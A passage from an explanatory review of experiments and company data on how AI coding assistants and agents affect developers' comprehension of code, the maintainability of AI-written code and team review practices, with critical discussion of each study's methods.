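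AI assistants make that assumption doubtful. In several recent experiments, programmers completed a task with or without AI, and researchers then tested what they knew.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, what pieces of code did, and how to find errors.

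The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did the work. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01).

The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The average probably understates how much the assistant helped, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, partly because the others lost time on ordinary Python details such as string formatting. Shen and Tamkin added hints about those details for the main study, which left little routine work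 for the AI to take over. This partly explains why the speed gain in the main study was not significant.

The groups differed most on debugging questions and least on questions about reading code. Participants without AI had made more mistakes during the tasks and fixed them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this taught those participants to debug. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers had not planned in advance to compare the groups by type of question.

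Anthropic calls the participants "mostly junior", though more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Participants without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so beginners alone do not seem to explain the result.

The quiz tested developers' knowledge of Trio, not their understanding of a system, so a developer could do badly on it and still know how their own two functions worked.

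### Questions about one's own program

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understood the program they had just built. They gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to make a web game called zic-zac-zoe, a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a whole row or column.

Half the students had a coding agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt the examples. Both tools used GPT-4.1. The experiment therefore compared two ways of using AI that differed mainly in who wrote the code. Balepur and colleagues restricted the chatbot instead of banning AI because participants often break such bans. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots,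 between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

The students did not know a test would follow. Since no two programs were the same, a language model prepared up to 12 questions from each student's own code. Some questions tested memory. For example, a student might have to pick which of two equivalent pieces of code was in their program, or select from a list the function names their program contained. Other questions showed a piece of the student's code and asked what it was for, or what would happen if somebody changed it in a certain way. Students could not look at the rest of their program.

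Agent users did much worse overall than chatbot users, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. They picked out their own code 59% of the time, little better than guessing between the two options, while chatbot users did so 96% of the time. Agent users scored 70% against 79% on the names in their program, and 63% against 86% on what a piece of code was for. But the two groups were practically equal on the effect of a change, at 74% and 75%.

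The equal scores matter because much of a maintainer's work is predicting the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved but not its code. Scores of about 75% don't suggest an easy test, though. A more likely problem is that students could answer from general knowledge. In one question, students saw the function that draws the board and had to predict what would happen if its loop left out the last row. Anyone who can read JavaScript can work that out without having seen the program.

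Some questions about purpose had the same weakness. One was about how a style rule labelled "body" selects parts of a page, which is general knowledge about web pages. Agent users may have done worse on such questions because the chatbot users had just spent most of an hour practising. The clearest finding is therefore that agent users remembered less of their code. It is less clear how much worse they would have been at reasoning about it with the whole program in front of them.

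### Extending the game without the agent

The students then had 20 minutes to extend their own game. They had to add a reset button, colour the symbols and let players win by occupying all four corners. Everyone had only the restricted chatbot for this.

Agent users met slightly more of the requirements, by about four percentage points, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.71). Balepur and colleagues used a statistical model to split it into parts. With scores from 0 to 1, the estimates are

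0.177 (better first version) − 0.204 (poorer comprehension) + 0.065 (everything else) = 0.038.

According to this model, starting with a more complete game helped agent users about as much as understanding it less well held them back. A student whose first version already detected wins only had to add the four-corner rule, while the others had to write working win detection first.

The agent users' small lead reversed when Balepur and colleagues controlled for how complete the first version was. The reversal may reflect differences in programming skill rather than agents leaving people less able to extend a program of the same quality. Better programmers produced more complete games with the chatbot, but skill made little difference with the agent because the agent did most of the programming. A chatbot user with a complete game was therefore probably a stronger programmer than an agent user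 with an equally complete one, and stronger programmers may be better at extending a game whichever tool they used. The researchers adjusted for scores on a 12-question test of web programming, which should remove some of this bias, but probably not all.

The estimate for comprehension has a similar problem, because students' understanding of their code was not randomly assigned. The random assignment supports the more modest conclusion that agent users were neither clearly better nor clearly worse at extending their games. They also had to extend them without the tool that had written the code, which most working developers would still have.

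### Searching for planted faults

In an experiment published in November 2026, Oertel and colleagues compared generated code with code participants had written themselves and with code they had never seen. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each was given three small Java problems that could be solved with a single method: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice.

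Each participant solved one problem by hand, solved another with a chat assistant based on the open model Qwen3-32B, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which problem went with which condition. Participants had to revise each solution until it passed a set of tests. Because everyone took part in all three conditions, differences in skill between people matter less here than in the other two experiments.

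The experimenter then planted faults in the code, for instance by turning a plus into a minus or shifting a number by one. Each participant searched for four faults in each of their own two solutions, and five in a ready-made solution to the third problem. They had not known this was coming, and they had to find the faults by reading the code alone.

| | Self-written code | Generated code | Unseen code |
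|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average length of search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Modelled time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

People understood generated code less well than code they had written, but much better than code they had never seen. In a model that adjusts for experience, task and order, they needed about 9 seconds more per fault in generated code than in their own code, and about 46 seconds less than in unseen code. Writing a prompt, checking the answer and fitting it into the program seem to have given participants most of the benefit of writing the code themselves.

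The participants in this experiment came away with a fairly good understanding of a small program even though an AI had written much of it. The idea that AI fills systems with code that nobody ever understood therefore doesn't describe their case, though it may describe code that a developer merges unread.

The advantage of generated over unseen code is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The advantage of self-written over generated code is less certain, as it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043). The 95% confidence interval for the time saved per fault in self-written code runs from about 1% to 38%, so the true saving could be tiny or substantial.

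In the comparison with unseen code, participants were also new to the problem the code solved. Some of their advantage with generated code may therefore come from having thought about grades or invoices for a quarter of an hour, rather than from having read the code. A developer who inherits a colleague's module usually knows neither the code nor the problem, so the comparison is a reasonable guide to inheriting code. It is a weaker guide to how much people learn from reading what an AI has written.

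Memory explains part of the results. Participants said they had found 59% of the faults in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% of those in generated code. Five also said their mistakes while programming had shown them where to look, which supports Shen and Tamkin's explanation for the gap in debugging.

Using the assistant cut the average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds. The later search for faults took only 30 seconds longer in generated code than in self-written code, so a developer would have to repeat it about 20 times to use up the time saved. Missed faults could be more serious than the extra search time. Participants missed an average of 0.8 out of four faults in generated code and 0.46 in self-written code, a difference of about one fault in every three programs.

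Participants did not use the time they saved to check the generated code more thoroughly. Screen recordings showed that they ran the program and its tests about as often in both conditions, and ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially. If they had spent the ten minutes they saved studying the code, they might have understood it as well as code they had written themselves, but the AI would then have saved them no time.

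### Two studies without a clear difference

The programs in these experiments were new, whereas most maintenance involves existing code. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) gave 15 graduate students part of a sports analytics website, about 3,800 lines long. The students worked on two similar features, one without AI and one with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After each feature, they answered eight questions about the code, such as which file to change for a new error message or what deleting a certain block would do.

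The participants did much better on the task with Copilot, passing an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. Their comprehension hardly changed, at 48% with Copilot and 52% without it (p = 0.59).

This result does not show that Copilot leaves understanding intact. Everyone worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the website when they started using Copilot. That should have raised their second score, and since it didn't rise, Copilot may have reduced their understanding. Tiredness could also have lowered the second score, as the session lasted nearly two hours. With only 15 people, the study could have missed a loss as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found. The questions were also mostly about the original code, so they would not have revealed poor knowledge of what Copilot had added.

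The study is more useful as a warning against taking working code as a sign that its author understands it, as teachers and managers often do. Qiao and colleagues found no significant link between how many tests students passed when using Copilot and how well they understood the code. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first answer, but scored 5 out of 15 on comprehension.

*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension through the AIRELI Persona Taxonomy* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) also used an unfamiliar codebase, with 21 participants. Qiao and colleagues cite it as showing comparable comprehension with and without AI. Tavantzis and colleagues instead report that "AI-steered" participants completed their tasks but were significantly less able to explain and transfer what they knew.

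The two descriptions are compatible because the second concerns only some of the participants. Oertel and colleagues report both that there was no major difference between the conditions overall and that the AI-steered developers had poor comprehension. The study is therefore not evidence that AI lowers comprehension in general. The finding about AI-steered developers is also tentative, because dividing 21 people by how they relied on AI leaves few in each group.

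### Whether the style of use matters

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings of their AI group and sorted most of the participants into six styles of use.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
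| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, about the same as the group without AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. AI may still do some harm to people who ask it questions, though Anthropic's summary encourages readers to think about which habits preserve learning.

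The table can't support that conclusion. Each row has only two to seven people, so one unusual participant can change the average a lot. The top and bottom halves were also divided by score, so some difference between them was inevitable. Most importantly, participants chose their own style. Someone who already understands this kind of programming can ask a good conceptual question and write the code unaided, while someone who is lost may have little choice but to paste in error messages.

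In other experiments, people who handed over more of the work also tended to understand less. Qiao and colleagues divided their 15 students into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half. When using Copilot, the higher-scoring half switched from writing code to reviewing it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the lower-scoring half. The lower-scoring half spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, while the higher-scoring half spent 8%. In the study by Oertel and colleagues, participants took longer to find faults if more of their solution came from the AI, or if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts.

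Balepur and colleagues found that agent users who accepted changes one file at a time scored 78% on comprehension, while those who let changes through automatically scored 62%. The careful reviewers had also done better on an earlier web programming test. They still scored below the chatbot users, who averaged about 84% if the four kinds of question count equally. Reviewing an agent's work carefully may therefore not make up for not having written it, though only seven students reviewed this way.

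The experiments had conflicting results on whether people who ask AI for explanations understand the code better. In Shen and Tamkin's study, those who asked tended to score high. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code scored 64%, slightly below those who copied the task into the prompt. Students who phrased their requests in terms of the code, for example by naming the page element they wanted to change, did best, at 74%. Some of the six may have asked for an explanation because they were already confused.

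Heavy delegation resembles cognitive surrender and plausibly reduces understanding. But the studies could agree because weaker programmers delegate more in all of them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to assign styles at random, for example by requiring some agent users to predict each change before they see it. They would also need to record styles the same way in every study. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) proposes a method for this that combines prompts, screen recordings and participants' explanations, and scores understanding of the process separately from understanding of the solution.

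### Whether developers notice

The experiments give some reason to think people notice gaps in their understanding, at least of code they have just produced, although many practitioners worry that cognitive debt builds up unnoticed. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who rated their own understanding higher also tended to score higher. Agent users reported weaker understanding than chatbot users but still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

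Oertel and colleagues also report that people who rated their understanding higher found faults faster. However, 18 of the 33 participants who gave ratings said they understood the generated code and their own code equally well, so for many, either there was no difference or they didn't notice one.

These results differ from those of Shaw and Nave, whose participants became more confident when they had a chatbot that was often wrong. The tasks may explain the difference, because a person who accepts a wrong answer to a puzzle gets no sign that anything is missing, while a programmer who has pasted in a function knows that they did not write it. If developers generally know when they don't understand their code, a team could find gaps in understanding by asking them, and some cognitive debt would be a deliberate choice. One of Oertel and colleagues' participants admitted to stopping once the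 tests passed, and called this a problem for their future self.

### From an hour's exercise to a working system

No participant worked on a task for more than about an hour, and most of the programs were small enough to read in a few minutes. This probably makes the gap look smaller than it would in a large system, because a developer can reread a single unfamiliar method but can't reread half a million lines before every change. Three participants in Oertel and colleagues' study saw little difference in tasks this small and expected the difference to grow with the size of the program. But most of the code in a large system is new to any given developer, so the comparison between generated and unseen code may be more relevant there, and it favours the developer who used AI.

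The researchers also tested people soon after they had finished, and none of these experiments retested them months later. Much of the advantage of writing code by hand came from remembering it, and such memories fade. After six months, the person who wrote a function might find its bugs no faster than someone who generated it with AI. Or writing it might leave a lasting grasp of the design after the details are forgotten, in which case the gap would persist or even widen.

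People may also learn more when they expect to need the knowledge. Oertel and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues on cognitive offloading, in which people who relied on a tool remembered less afterwards. The effect almost disappeared when participants knew about the memory test in advance and had to use the tool. Neither Balepur and colleagues nor Oertel and colleagues warned their participants about the test, whereas a developer who will have to repair a program has a reason to study it. But expecting a test may not be enough under time pressure. Shen and Tamkin's participants knew that a quiz would follow but were told to work as fast as they could, and those with AI still learned less.

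All the participants in two of the main studies, Balepur's and Qiao's, were students. They have less experience maintaining code than professional developers, and perhaps less reason to care about a game they will never open again. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that experience doesn't remove the effect, but their participants all used a library that was new to them. An expert who generates code in a familiar field may understand it at a glance.

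The AI models are a more serious limitation. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B are far weaker than the agents developers use in late 2026. When Oertel and colleagues gave their model only the description of the grading problem, its first attempt failed in all ten trials. Participants who used it for that problem therefore had to engage with the code to work out what was wrong. A current agent would probably have solved the problem at once, so they would not have needed to read the solution. Better models could therefore leave developers with less understanding than these experiments found. They may also write clearer code and explain it more accurately, and developers may have to step in less often. Oertel and colleagues thought a stronger model could move the result in either direction.

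None of these four experiments tested whether people knew why their program had one design and not another. A student whose agent stored the game board as a single list might know what the list does without knowing that a grid was possible. The exercises were probably too small for such choices to matter much.

The experiments tested individuals, but software usually belongs to a team. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 50% chance of being able to explain any given module. At least one of them could then explain about 97% of the modules. If AI lowered each person's chance by 15 percentage points, to 35%, the team's coverage would fall by only about 9 points, to 88%. These figures are invented, and the assumption of independence is optimistic, because often only one person has worked closely on a module, and the team then loses as much understanding of it as that person does.

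## Experiments on maintaining AI-written code and on AI as a substitute for understanding

Developers often inherit code they didn't write and have to work it out for themselves, so its clarity matters more to them than what its author understood. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code written with AI is harder for such developers to extend. The experiment had two phases and 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

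In the first phase, participants extended the search function of RecipeFinder, a Java web application of about 2,500 lines. Developers who preferred working with AI assistants produced 39 valid solutions with them, and others produced 37 without AI. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and changed the search to include cost. They were told not to use AI. Forty of them worked on code written with AI, and 35 on code written without it.

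The newcomers took a median of 136 minutes with the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes with the other code, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). The finished programs were also of similar quality, averaging 8.49 and 8.44 (p = 0.24) on CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when code contains patterns that people find hard to follow. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of earlier studies, found that they usually inferred maintainability from properties of the code, as CodeHealth does, and did not measure the later work of changing it.

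### The code and its author

Balepur and colleagues and Oertel and colleagues found that people knew code less well if an AI had written it for them. Borg and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this, because the second phase of their experiment tested the code on people who were all new to it, rather than testing what its authors knew. Anything an author had failed to learn could affect these newcomers only through the code itself.

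The newcomers also had no contact with the code's authors. In a company they could often ask the author questions, though an author who had used AI to write the code might have less to tell them. Naur's group B relied on this kind of help when group A reviewed its proposals. The experiment didn't include such help, so it can't show what a team loses when the author can't answer.

The study found no significant difference, but it could have missed a real one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in median times runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted code. That code is therefore unlikely to have taken twice as long to extend, but it could have taken a fifth longer. The researchers wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them an 80% chance of detecting a large effect (0.66 standard deviations) and only a 17% chance of detecting a small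 one (0.2). The times were also imprecise, because about half of all participants took breaks and many of them later estimated their own hours.

The task was easy for some people, including one participant who needed fewer than ten lines and could follow the pattern of the previous change. Work like this can expose a confusing function, but it is a weak test of whether a design will hold up through fifty changes. Only a third of the 225 people assigned to the second phase submitted a valid solution, so code that a newcomer couldn't work with would be missing from the results. There is no sign that AI-assisted code made more people give up, since the researchers invited about three people for each first-phase solution and similar numbers finished in both groups.

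Borg and colleagues worry more about the amount of code than about its style. One first-phase participant, pushing the AI as far as it would go, added 10,788 lines to the 2,500-line application. Most of them were comments, tests and a styling library, and the result had the second-highest CodeHealth score of the phase. A system can become too large to understand even if every file in it is easy to read. The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common.

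Data from real projects are harder to interpret. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that developers and agents changed agent-written files less often than human-written ones, and that humans did about 83% of this maintenance. The agent-written files may have changed less because they were stable, but the study could not rule out that they had few users or that developers avoided them because they were hard to understand.

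### AI as a reader of old code

An AI could perhaps explain a system that nobody on the team understands. Two of Borg and colleagues' first-phase participants used AI only to learn the Java framework and then wrote the code by hand. They gained domain expertise, which is easier for an AI to supply because many books and websites describe popular frameworks, whereas usually nothing public describes how a particular company's system works.

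De Luca, Santilli and colleagues (2026), in *CIAO*, removed all comments from the code in 22 repositories and had GPT-5 write an architecture document for each. Each document was then judged by a developer who had worked on that repository. Sixteen of the 22 developers agreed that the document matched the architecture, and 11 would use it as a reliable reference. Nineteen agreed that the description of the system's components was accurate, the most for any part of the document. The overview of the system's purpose and scope drew the most disagreement, from four developers.

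This pattern makes sense because the components are visible in the code, but the purpose often is not. The study is still a favourable test, since 20 of the 22 judges were researchers or doctoral students, mostly assessing modest projects they knew well. They could spot errors in the document that a team might miss if it needed the document because its experts had left.

Old business software contains many rules, such as when a late payment incurs a fee. *AgentModernize* (2026) measured how many of these rules an AI system could extract from legacy code, using a human expert's list as the standard. The AI found 92.3% of the listed rules, and 90.2% of the rules it reported were correct by that standard. In one scenario, it missed three rules about service deadlines that were inside nested conditions. At its average rate, the AI would miss about 100 rules in software that had 1,300, and the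 team wouldn't know which ones.

The expert's list was also incomplete. In one scenario, it contained fewer than half of the extracted rules, but the extra ones were plausible business decisions that the expert had left out. Using the extracted rules was harder than finding them. When the system generated new code, it scored only 23.0% on the end-to-end measure, mainly because the new code failed to preserve rules the system had already extracted.

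AI explanations can also seem better than they are. Sas and colleagues, besides having agents rebuild software from reconstructed design documents, had another language model rate such documents from 1 to 5. The best of the three models that wrote them averaged 4.3 for consistency and 4.1 for clarity, but only 3.0 for correctness. Nobody had calibrated the rating model against people, so only the differences between the scores mean much.

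Much COBOL software has no remaining expert or document to check an explanation against. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for such cases, which the IT services company Infosys has put into use. Three models summarise the same piece of code, and a fourth compares the company's summary with each of the other two. If one comparison scores 10 and the other scores 0 because the summaries disagree, the average is 5 and a person reviews the company's summary.

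This is a sensible way to decide what people should check first, but it can't show that a summary is right, because all three models may make the same mistake on an unusual COBOL construct. The person who reviews the doubtful cases also has to know the system, or at least COBOL, and AI is being used because such people are scarce.

### Old faults that reviewers missed

A claim that code contains a fault is easier to check than a claim about what the code is for, because a developer can run the program and see it fail. AI has found such faults in code that experts had examined for decades. In November 2024, Google reported that test programs written by a language model had exposed a memory error in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The error had probably been there for about twenty years. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a 27-year-old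 fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg.

Maintainers can therefore understand their code well and still miss things that an AI finds. But finding a fault doesn't require understanding the whole system. A program that writes past the end of a block of memory is wrong whatever its purpose, so a model can look for that error without knowing what the program is for. Published discoveries also leave out the failed attempts. In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on Linux code with a fault he already knew about, and it found the fault in eight runs. Models have improved greatly since, but a team still needs a person or a test to separate real faults from false alarms.

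### A map of what the agent built

Explanations written after the code may come too late for developers whose agents change it every few minutes. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that shows a graph of a project's main functions and their connections next to the chat window, and updates it whenever the agent changes something. Sixteen developers used a coding agent to extend a Python text-formatting library three times in succession. Half had the graph and half had only the chat. Afterwards they answered questions about the project, which they could still inspect.

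All 48 attempts at the tasks passed their tests, but when developers explained the features they had just delivered, their median comprehension score was 6.0 out of 16 with the graph and 5.5 without it.

The graph may have changed what people learned. Each group earned 44 points, but the graph users earned 37 for knowing how components relate and 7 for knowing where code is, compared with 27 and 17 for the chat users. Knowing the relationships is probably more useful for predicting what a change will affect, since a search can find the location. These scores are only tentative evidence, because each group had eight people and the analysis followed an inconclusive main result. The graph also didn't make people check the agent's work, since all eight graph users admitted accepting at least some changes without really looking at them.

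### Agents that maintain their own code

A team might not need to understand its code if agents could maintain it indefinitely. *SWE-CI* (2026) points out that this ability shows only over a series of changes in which later work depends on earlier decisions. Agents have done much worse on such work than on single tasks. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, December 2025) reported that GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of the single issues in a standard benchmark, but only 22.9% of longer tasks that required coordinated changes across many files. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents built on their own code through 98 milestones while their pass rate fell from 80% to 38%.

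Agents' scores may fall on later tasks because those tasks are harder or because of the agents' own earlier work. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated these explanations. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from their own. The comparison covered five agent systems, each with two models.

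The share of new tasks that agents completed was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. The gap was wider when the tests for earlier tasks also had to pass, as the table shows.

| State of the agent's own code before the new task | Attempts | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
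| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The damage came from failures in the agents' earlier changes, which they hardly ever repaired. When those changes had been correct, the agents did as well with their own code as with the developers'. This fits Borg and colleagues' finding that AI-assisted code was not clearly worse for human newcomers. But even the best combination of system and model completed all three changes without a failure in only 24% of cases.

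These figures probably overstate the problem for a well-run team. The agents never saw the tests used to score them, whereas developers normally keep tests with the code and run them after each change. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, which a person would notice. The two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, were also weaker than the best available in late 2026. Pan and colleagues had no human newcomers attempt the tasks, so the scores don't show whether newcomers would have done better than the agents.

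One case resembles Naur's story of the two compiler teams. The task was to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The human developer defined the replacements once for the whole module, while the agent rewrote only the places the task exercised. The agent later failed a task it could solve when it started from the developer's version.

An experiment with older models did find that agents had more difficulty working on agent-written code, even when it passed its tests. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed functions from real projects and had agents write them again. They kept only the versions that passed the same tests as the human originals, then gave agents a further task on both. Agents usually did worse on the agent-written version, by up to 13.1 percentage points, although in a few comparisons they did equally well or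 better. In 454 cases, agents succeeded with only one of the two versions, and it was the human one 64% of the time.

Common complexity measures mostly did not explain the difference. The clearest signs were small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. Suppose the original function stops with an error if a customer record is missing, and the agent's version returns an empty record instead. If no test covers a missing record, both versions pass the tests. A later change that relies on the error may then send a bill to a customer with no name.

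For correct code, Pan and colleagues' result is consistent with a disadvantage of at most about half a percentage point, so the two studies disagree. Newer models may write code that is easier to build on. The projects also differed. Half of those in Pan and colleagues' study had fewer than about 1,750 lines, and an untested difference has fewer places to matter in a small project.

### What tests and proofs guarantee

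A passing test shows that a program gave the expected result for one input under the test's conditions. It may not show whether the program handles other inputs correctly, even those that run the same lines. According to Anthropic, automated tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without revealing the fault. Tests are also less independent if an agent writes them along with the code, because the same misreading of the request can end up in both.

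A machine-checked proof guarantees that a program meets its specification for every permitted input, provided that the verifier is sound and the programming language and machine are described accurately. For example, the computer scientist Jon Bentley had published an argument that a well-known search method was correct, and the method was correct for ordinary whole numbers. In 2006 the programmer Joshua Bloch reported that the version in Java's standard library, which had been in use for about nine years, failed on very large lists. It added two list positions to find the midpoint, and the sum could exceed the largest number that Java's integers can hold. A proof that modelled Java's integers accurately would have exposed the fault.

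No proof can show that the specification itself is right. Suppose an insurer refunds the unused part of a yearly premium when a customer cancels, and somebody specifies the refund as

refund = premium × days remaining / 365.

An agent writes the code, and a proof confirms that it follows this formula for every premium and date. The specification would also pass Henniger and colleagues' check for ambiguity. A customer pays £730 for a 366-day policy, running from 1 March 2027 to 29 February 2028, and cancels before the first day. The program follows the specification and refunds 730 × 366 / 365, or £732, which is £2 more than the insurer received.

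Tests based on the formula would pass too. Adding a requirement that no refund exceed the premium would reveal the mistake, because no program can satisfy both requirements for a 366-day policy, so the proof would fail. To think of that requirement, somebody has to know what a refund is for.

If only the formula remains, the next maintainer has the harder task of working out whether the number is an oversight or a term that the insurer agreed with its customers, since some financial contracts deliberately count every year as 365 days. The code and the proof would be the same in either case. An AI that read them could point out the £2, but the team would need the contract or someone who remembered the decision to find out whether it was intended.

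## Records from engineering teams that use AI

Companies record how many changes developers make, who reviews each one and which ones are later undone, but they rarely test whether anyone on a team could explain something like the insurer's extra £2. Researchers have used these records to study firms where AI now writes much of the code.

### A company that ordered a doubling of output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull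 requests to AI.

| | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

AI may not account for the whole increase, because output rose across the company in early 2026 and He and colleagues could not tell how much of that rise came from AI. They estimated that AI raised output to between 1.5 and 2.1 times its earlier level. When a developer adopted AI, the gain was about 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories it was 12% and not statistically significant, though these also used older technology.

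Reviewers did not obviously rush AI-written changes. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author, and they received about 9% more human comments. But the company had three times as many pull requests as before and only one and a half times as many reviewers, so it merged more changes without human review.

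Before the order, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 before the order, and about 99 of the 310 had no human review, roughly nine times as many. The number with a written comment from a reviewer rose from about 39 to 65, but the share with one nearly halved. The company's code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines over the period.

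Code review spreads knowledge through a team as well as catching faults, so this shift probably left more code that only its author, or nobody, had looked at. The records can't confirm that, because a reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read every line. He et al. did not test what anyone knew.

### What a steady revert rate means

Reverts, which undo merged changes, fell slightly as a share of pull requests over the period. The number of reverts per developer grew by about 1.4 times, according to the researchers' model, but the number of pull requests grew faster.

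He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon afterwards. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, developers were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. They were also about five points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general.

These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Simple changes kept breaking the product of Storey's student team, and a company with the same problem would probably have had more reverts or hurried fixes.

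However, a revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a change and decides to undo that change. Reviewers who look at less code may notice fewer faults. A developer with a coding agent may also find it easier to ask for a repair than to undo the change. Some faults, such as the one behind Microsoft's outage in November 2026, take months to appear. The share of AI-written pull requests rose most steeply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so much of the AI-written code was less than six months old when the study ended.

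One would also expect a steady revert rate from a team that is losing its understanding of code that works. The loss would matter when somebody had to change that code in a way the agent could not manage, and He and colleagues did not measure how often that happened. They acknowledge that reverts and quick fixes do not capture incidents or maintainability.

### Much more code, slightly more software

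Doubling the number of pull requests does not double the amount of finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, combining public activity with Microsoft's records of who used which tools. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

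Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits. They worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, which are versions packaged for users. They wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as before. Similarly, the number of new apps in app stores rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

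Dividing the two averages gives about 13 times as much code per release. If the new code goes into releases, people probably no longer learn everything in each one, which Lehman thought they had to do. But developers may throw much of the code away. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. They did not measure understanding, and activity on GitHub does not reveal it.

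Demirer and colleagues explain the shortfall by the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for this work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. To see what that means, let X be the amount of code, H the human work and Y the output, and give code and human work equal weight (the weights here are invented). Then

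Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

Records from inside companies also suggest that review is the obstacle. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from 718 firms, including data from their task-tracking systems. After firms adopted coding agents, pull requests rose by 23%, but the number of completed tasks did not rise significantly, and the estimates make a rise of more than 12% unlikely. Reviews took longer, reviewers commented more, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

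Reviewers may spend some of a slow review working out what the code does, so slowness is not necessarily a bad sign for understanding. But it gives managers a reason to cut human review, because producing more code does little to increase releases if the code has to wait for review. The company that He and colleagues studied relieved the pressure by letting AI review more of the changes, which would also reduce what its developers learned from reviewing.

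### Trials with experienced developers

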